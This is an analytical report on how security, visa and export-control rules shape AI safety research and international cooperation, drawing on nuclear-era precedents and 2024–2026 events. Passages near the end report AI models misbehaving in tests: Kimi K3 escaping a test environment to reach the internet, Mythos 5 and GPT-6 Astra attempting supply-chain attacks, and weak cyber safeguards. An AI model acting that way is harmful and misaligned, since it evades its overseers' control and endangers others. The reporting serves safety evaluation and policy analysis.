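Kai Chen, a Canadian who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, had lived in the United States for 12 years when the government denied Chen a green card in April 2025. Chen moved to Vancouver and planned to keep working for OpenAI from there. Donovan counts this among the departures that weaken American science. But Chen's colleagues later suggested that the original paperwork might have been faulty, and no public evidence connects the denial to security concerns.

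Objections to military work have also led people in AI to leave their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in 1987, partly because he didn't want Pentagon money, and Toronto became one of the birthplaces of modern AI as a result. He later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and became a prominent voice on AI risk. In 2018, about a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and thousands more signed a protest letter. Google let the contract lapse, but in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

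In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement to supply the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, should have received more deliberation. Like the Google employees, she objected to how the military might use the technology. A safety researcher may share that objection and still be glad to run classified tests, or may support the military but hate the secrecy. Employers who treat both objections as a general reluctance to work on defence will misjudge whom they can recruit.

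### The options under tighter rules

If clearance and nationality rules spread to most tests of dangerous capabilities, a safety researcher would have roughly five options. The table's entries are judgments based on the rules and cases in the United States and Britain.

| Option | Access to models | Freedom to publish | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared government work | Unreleased models, when companies share them | Low, with review that may last for life | Can resign, but the secrecy duties remain |
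| AI company | The deepest, unless a rule excludes her | The company decides | Easy for citizens, risky for people on work visas |
| University | Mostly public and open-weight models | High | Easy, though foreign students depend on their visas |
| Testing nonprofit | Whatever each company agrees to | Fairly high, apart from redactions | Easy, but few similar employers exist |
| Another country | Often still depends on American companies | Depends on the employer | Coming back may be hard |

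Working at a company is the obvious choice for an American who wants to study the newest models, but it carries a visa risk for foreigners. Someone on an H-1B or O-1 visa who quits generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A researcher who resigns because she thinks her employer is about to release a dangerous model could lose her right to live in the US as well as her salary. Visa rules can therefore discourage people from speaking up about safety, even if nobody intended that effect.

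Contracts can also limit where employees work and what they say. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but Britain sometimes does, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff out of rival companies for up to a year. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after the agreements became public.

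Moving to London would free a Canadian researcher from American visas but not from American export controls. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, for example, applied to Canadians in Toronto as much as to those in San Francisco. The researcher would gain most from moving if she joined a government body such as UK AISI, which has its own agreements with the companies, or worked on open-weight models.

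An interpretability researcher whom a nationality rule would exclude from a company can work well at a university. The open-weight models available there lag behind the newest models, which matters little for studying how models represent deception in general but a great deal for testing whether the newest model can break into a power grid. Tighter rules would therefore tend to move foreign researchers towards theory, interpretability and older models, and leave a smaller group of citizens to study the newest dangers.

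The effects also depend on career stage. American visa changes mostly burden newcomers, while China's travel approvals affect people who have already succeeded. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at a Singapore institute, predicted that elite researchers could keep moving while students and mid-career engineers moved less. That may hold for America, where a famous scientist can get an O-1 visa, but the September reports suggest that in China the elite may be the least free to go. Li also thought that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", the practical knowledge people pick up by working together. Safety testing relies on a lot of this knowledge, such as a feel for whether a bad result comes from the model or from a flaw in the test.

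### Separating security rules from other causes

Many researchers change jobs for pay, not because of security policy. UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what frontier companies pay. A researcher who leaves AISI for Anthropic may want more money, more computing power than a government office or university can offer, or simply to live in San Francisco.

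The timing of the American decline also suggests other causes. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* dates the fall in net inflow to late 2022, more than two years before the visa changes of 2025. American technology companies were laying off staff then, and China's AI industry was becoming a better place to work. Chinese-born researchers who had recently gone home told The Economist about good jobs, interesting work and being near their families. American suspicion was part of the background, as it had been in the departures after the China Initiative, but these researchers had several reasons to leave and might have left without it.

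Donovan's list of departures has the same problem, since it combines refused green cards, lost grants and federal layoffs, which each need a different remedy. Relaxing vetting rules, for example, would not help a scientist whose laboratory had lost its funding.

The June letter allows an unusually clean comparison, because Anthropic's locked-out foreign staff had the same pay scales, computing power and managers as their American colleagues. If the foreign staff started applying for other jobs at a higher rate than the Americans, and the gap was wider than at OpenAI over the same months, the letter would be the most likely reason. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because OpenAI's foreign staff also knew from the news that their company could be next.

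## International cooperation on AI safety under security rules

A safety researcher who can't get a visa or permission to travel can still work with colleagues abroad, for example by exchanging draft papers, test questions or access to a model. Different rules cover each of these, so a government can end one kind of cooperation while barely affecting another.

### What has to cross the border

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide cooperation into coordination, where countries pursue a shared goal separately, and collaboration, where they do the work together. For example, ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, while British and American teams collaborate when they test the same model. Coordination needs little more than an agreed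 text, but collaborators have to exchange things that security rules may restrict.

| Form of cooperation | What crosses the border | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Access to a model, test tasks, transcripts | Export controls, clearance rules, a company's refusal |
| Shared methods | Test software, written procedures, advice | Very little if the methods are public; export controls if they are secret and on a control list |
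| Coauthored papers | Drafts, data, conversation | Funders' checks on foreign ties; export controls if the authors accept limits on publication |
| Conferences | People, papers, fees | Visas, travel approvals, sanctions |
| Incident reports | An account of what went wrong | Classification, a company's confidentiality |

Coauthored papers are the easiest form of cooperation to count. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country since 2017, when China overtook Britain. The data end in 2022, so they cover only the first years of the general decline in US–China coauthorship. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign coauthor.

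### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons provide the best precedent for helping a rival avoid accidents. In late 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, were already working on a remedy called a permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that prevents a nuclear explosion until someone enters the right code. The first were simple combination locks. Later versions sat deep inside the weapon and disabled it after several wrong codes. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962.

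An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States had a reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, apparently with Soviet readers in mind. According to some accounts, American scientists also explained them privately to Soviet colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs, but the speech is the best-documented step, and it conveyed little more than the idea of the locks.

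A competent weapons engineer needed little more than the idea. McNaughton could explain why a lock was useful and roughly how it worked without revealing how an American bomb was built. The Soviet Union later put code locks on its own weapons, but its leaders also had their own reasons to stop officers from firing without orders, so it's hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed.

### Ding's account of when sharing works

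In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States managed to share this technology with the Soviet Union but had mixed results in later cases. He argues that a common interest in avoiding accidents isn't enough, and that sharing also depends on how complex the technology is. Engineers can explain a simple device in outline, but for a complex one they have to pass on practical details, often by working side by side, and those details reveal more about the weapons it protects. Governments will allow this only if the experts on both sides trust each other, which usually takes years of contact.

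By the 1990s, the locks on American nuclear weapons were complex and closely tied to the weapons' design. Chinese scientists were interested in them, but the Clinton administration declined to share them for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did start to cooperate on safeguarding nuclear material, but this cooperation ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

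Russian and American weapons scientists got much further. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, visited Russia's main weapons laboratory in February 1992, and the two sides spent the next two decades improving the security of Russian plutonium and uranium. After 2001 the United States also gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but did not share the locks it uses on its own nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

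These few cases differ in more than complexity, since Russia needed American money in the 1990s and China did not. But Ding's distinction is useful for AI safety, where some of the most valuable lessons are very simple. For example, a laboratory in Beijing can keep its hacking tests off the real internet without learning anything about an American model. A classifier that detects questions about nuclear weapons is much harder to share, because its designers relied on classified knowledge of which questions are worrying.

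### Pugwash

Scientists on both sides of the Cold War needed somewhere to develop that trust. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, helped organise the meeting and ran the later conferences for many years.

Participants in the Pugwash conferences came as individuals, and what they said did not commit their governments. Many also advised those governments, so good ideas from private conversations could reach ministers. At the 1962 conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic seismometers to detect underground nuclear tests with few visits by foreign inspectors. Their governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

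The idea survived the setback, and in 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The project showed that such measurements were possible. Two years later the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping arms-control talks along. That experiment came 26 years after the London proposal, and a field that changes as quickly as AI can't count on having that long.

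Security officials distrusted the Pugwash conferences. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee portrayed them as useful to Soviet propaganda. The staff were partly right, since Moscow chose its delegates and expected them to defend its policies. The meetings were still worth holding because the Americans knew this and could allow for it.

Soviet scientists took part in international meetings even though they needed the state's permission to attend, much as staff at leading Chinese AI companies now need approval to travel abroad. Exit controls therefore don't rule out similar meetings on AI safety. But they let the state decide who attends, and officials are likely to send senior professors and keep at home the company engineers who know the newest models.

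### The network of government testing bodies

Allied governments have built a more formal channel. In November 2024 the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco and founded a network to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to its mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The nine countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and China has never been a member.

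A year later, the network kept the same members but dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's December 2025 press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also have helped keep the United States involved, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

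The network's joint work has been modest and mostly public. In July 2025 members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. A year later they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which recommends that evaluators define a test's purpose before choosing the questions, keep settings and scoring comparable, try to get a model's best performance, and keep proper logs.

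Common testing methods make results comparable across countries. If Japanese testers let a model try a task once and Canadian testers let it try ten times, the same model can get very different scores, and neither government can use the other's result.

The network's members have also discussed secrecy. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold weapons-related questions, cyber datasets and details of how they got past a model's safeguards. All ten members could do this under most of the security rules now in force.

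### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely than the network as a whole. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models together, exchange staff, and share research and model access. They then examined two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December, according to the UK AI Security Institute's list of publications.

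The next model in that list that the two institutes tested together was Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published their assessment on 23 July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The average was step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, and step 28.5 for the best American models.

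The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The hardest goal is to turn a flaw into full control over what the target computer runs. The best American models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did it for none. By the 3/n rule, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7 percent. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

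The British name on the report makes it harder to dismiss as American propaganda against a competitor, which matters to readers outside the United States. But the test required little of what made cooperation remarkable in 2024. Moonshot had already released the model, so neither government had to persuade a company to share an unreleased one with a foreign state. NIST's account doesn't mention any contact with Moonshot about the weak safeguards, and no Chinese institute took part.

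### Whether American companies may share models with foreign governments

Since June 2026, it has been unclear whether companies are free to show unreleased American models to foreign testers. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national, so by its terms a British government tester needed a licence to use Mythos 5, just as a Chinese company did. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but governments learned that their access could end suddenly. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the letter undermined the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad and strengthened other countries' desire for AI they control.

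The voluntary framework that the administration finished in August raises a longer-lasting problem, because it could delay or prevent companies from sharing models with other governments. Trusted partners get a covered model only after the American government's review of up to 30 days, though a leaked draft had allowed 90, according to the law firm Freshfields. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

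Even if foreign governments qualify, it matters whether UK AISI must wait for the American review to end. If it must, and a company releases its model that same day, UK AISI's testers would get the model at the same time as the public, and it would already be in use when they found any dangerous flaw. They could do useful work only if the company delayed the release or the two governments tested in parallel. The order also calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). These might limit what American testers could tell their British partners, depending on how the unpublished framework applies them.

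The UK AI Security Institute has continued to test new American models since the framework was finished. On 28 September it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though this doesn't show that it had access to the model before release. Companies may hesitate to give the institute early access even if the framework permits it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only, and a company that shares this view would not want to anger the US government by showing a model to the UK first.

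The framework can't provide early access to Chinese models. A source told Axios that it works because American companies want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Testing a Chinese model before its release would require its developer's consent, and probably Beijing's.

### Contacts between the United States and China

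The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI risk only a little. President Biden and Xi Jinping first put AI on a summit agenda in November 2023. Officials from both countries held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the agreement included no way to check compliance.

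The International Dialogues on AI Safety, AI's closest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, have brought together Western and Chinese researchers since 2023. The participants include Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, the group recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems.

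In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore alongside a major machine-learning conference. The meeting led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors came from American companies and universities as well as Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It also argues that competitors can share some safety work because none would gain an advantage by withholding it, much as rival aircraft makers share air-safety information.

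The *Singapore Consensus* shows that researchers from the United States and China agree on what to study. Agreeing on a list of priorities is still coordination, as Bucknall and colleagues use the term, and is easier than doing the research together. A team from Stanford and Tsinghua that took up one of the priorities would face the same questions about funding, visas and export licences as before the agreement.

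China's government and companies have also made promises parallel to Western ones. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. A think tank under China's industry ministry later published its own set of commitments, which 17 companies signed. Making parallel promises doesn't require exchanging secrets, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone keeps them.

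### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

Conferences let researchers from rival countries meet without any agreement between their governments. In March 2026, a legal mistake endangered one of the most important of these conferences, NeurIPS. On 23 March, its organisers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a US Treasury search tool covering several sanctions lists. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the tool's results include dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

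The sanctions lists have different effects. Americans may not do business at all with people and companies on the main list. Megvii and CloudWalk are on a separate list, which bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies because of their alleged links to the military or to surveillance. That list doesn't forbid anyone to review papers by the companies' employees. But the organisers linked to a tool that combines the lists, so people at companies on the investment list were banned from publishing too.

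Chinese organisations reacted within days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, which has close government ties, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. The association stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend and said it would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference when judging funding applications. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) reports that at least six scholars publicly refused senior reviewing roles.

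The organisers backed down on 27 March. They changed the wording and linked to the narrower list instead, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal duties. The foundation behind the conference is American, so those duties remain, and an institution on the main list still can't take part.

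The reversal did not end the dispute. The Wire China found in April that some of the fallout had persisted, including refusals to review papers. But Chinese researchers have not withdrawn completely, as the conference's published list of organisers for 2026 includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The main meeting is in Sydney this December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, so authors who can't get an American visa could attend in Sydney or Paris instead.

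Scientific publishers have made similar mistakes before. In 2003 the Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that it needed a licence to edit papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran, but reversed the ruling in 2004. In 2019 the same institute stopped employees of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from reviewing papers, then let them back within days. In 2019 and 2026, lawyers read the law broadly because they feared severe penalties, and the organisations narrowed that reading only after researchers protested.

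If the Chinese association keeps its policy, a safety researcher in Beijing who needs its support has a reason to send her next paper on detecting deception to a domestic conference. American researchers could still read it if she posted it online, but they would be less likely to meet her, ask what didn't work, or plan an experiment with her.

### Which safety topics rivals could share

Existing guidance for academics covers collaborators' military links, sanctions lists and export-control lists, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that little of it deals with issues specific to a technology. They propose four risks to consider before working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

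They assess four areas of research for these risks and find two relatively safe. One is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it. The other is writing shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident-reporting standards. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but don't say rivals should avoid either.

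The table applies the four risks to two examples: a common form for reporting AI incidents and a joint cyber test of an unreleased model.

| Risk | Common incident form | Joint cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Makes AI more capable everywhere | Very low | Low, unless developers start training towards the test |
| Helps the rival catch up | Very low | High, because testers learn techniques for getting the best out of a model |
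| Reveals other secrets | Low, if the form leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed | High, because realistic tasks show which attacks a country knows or fears |
| Gives the rival a chance to do harm | Low, apart from attempts to skew the standard | High, because testers need access to the model and the test system |

Sharing information about incidents still works well under security rules. The UK AI Security Institute published a report on its August incident, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (one on software that other people will install). In its September evaluation, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A Chinese company could use these publications to check its own agents for the same behaviour without receiving anything that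 would help it build a better model.

However, companies can decline to fill in a form. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and companies don't like to publicise their failures. In August a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet, according to Ro Khanna's letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. The incident became public because an outsider ran the test and chose to report it. If it had happened inside Moonshot or an American company, a shared form would have helped only if the company was willing to use it.

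The joint cyber test looks as dangerous as Bucknall and colleagues' analysis would predict, but most of the danger comes from how much the two sides share. If American and Chinese institutes agreed on a public set of tasks, ran it separately on their own countries' models, and exchanged only the scores, neither would see the other's models, techniques or secret tasks. Each would still have to trust that the other had made a serious effort to test its best model, and both would have a motive to make their own models look harmless. Research on verification, which rivals can safely share, might help make such a test possible, because one of its aims is to prove that a reported result came from a particular model.

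The history of permissive action links, the locks inside nuclear weapons, supports judging research by its level of detail as well as its topic. An official who looked only at the topic would have forbidden any discussion of the locks, because the inside of a nuclear weapon is such a sensitive subject. McNaughton could discuss them because he described only the general idea. The testing network likewise publishes general advice on getting the best performance from a model, a subject whose details Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive.

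Verification has its own risks. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owners protect it, and a country that helps design a monitoring device could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. The arrangement worked for nearly two decades, until the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed.

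Two of the paper's contributors work at the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the International Dialogues, so they have an interest in finding topics that rivals can discuss. The paper also deliberately leaves out the benefits of discussing each topic. A low-risk exchange may achieve little, and a government can't decide whether to accept a higher risk without knowing what it would gain.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

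The most serious objection to sharing safety research is that much of it also makes models more useful, a side effect researchers call "capability externalities". The best-known example is training models on people's ratings. Similarly, asking a model to "think step by step" helps evaluators find out what it can do, but also gives other users better answers. A government that shares such methods with a rival may therefore speed up the rival's development of the systems it fears.

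A rough inequality shows what the decision depends on. Let r be the amount by which a method lowers the chance of a serious AI accident in the rival country, H the harm such an accident would do to the country that shares, and L what it would lose because the rival's AI improved. Sharing makes sense if

r × H > L

If a method lowered the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent, for example, r would be 0.01, and sharing would be worthwhile if L was less than a hundredth of H. H was enormous for the early nuclear locks, and L was close to zero because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. L could easily exceed rH for a training method that also produces a better chatbot.

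People on both sides of this argument point out that the rival would soon discover the method anyway, which makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better. If there is a 70 percent chance that Chinese researchers will find the method themselves, sharing it brings only 30 percent of the safety benefit and 30 percent of the loss, so whichever is larger remains larger.

The nuclear comparison also fails in one respect. Americans wanted the Kremlin to have firm control over Soviet weapons because they feared a rogue officer more than a deliberate attack. A method that makes an AI system obey its operators likewise reduces the danger of an accident, but it also makes the system more dependable for an army or a secret police force. A government will want its rivals to have the method if it worries mainly about losing control of AI, but not if it worries mainly about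 what those rivals would do with obedient AI. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact in the inequality and still disagree about L.

The objection is weakest against work that does not improve a model, such as incident reports, methods for isolating a test from the internet, and most ways of checking how much computing a company has used. Interpretability is harder to classify because a technique for finding deception inside a model can also show developers why the model fails at useful tasks, and nobody can know in advance which use will matter more.
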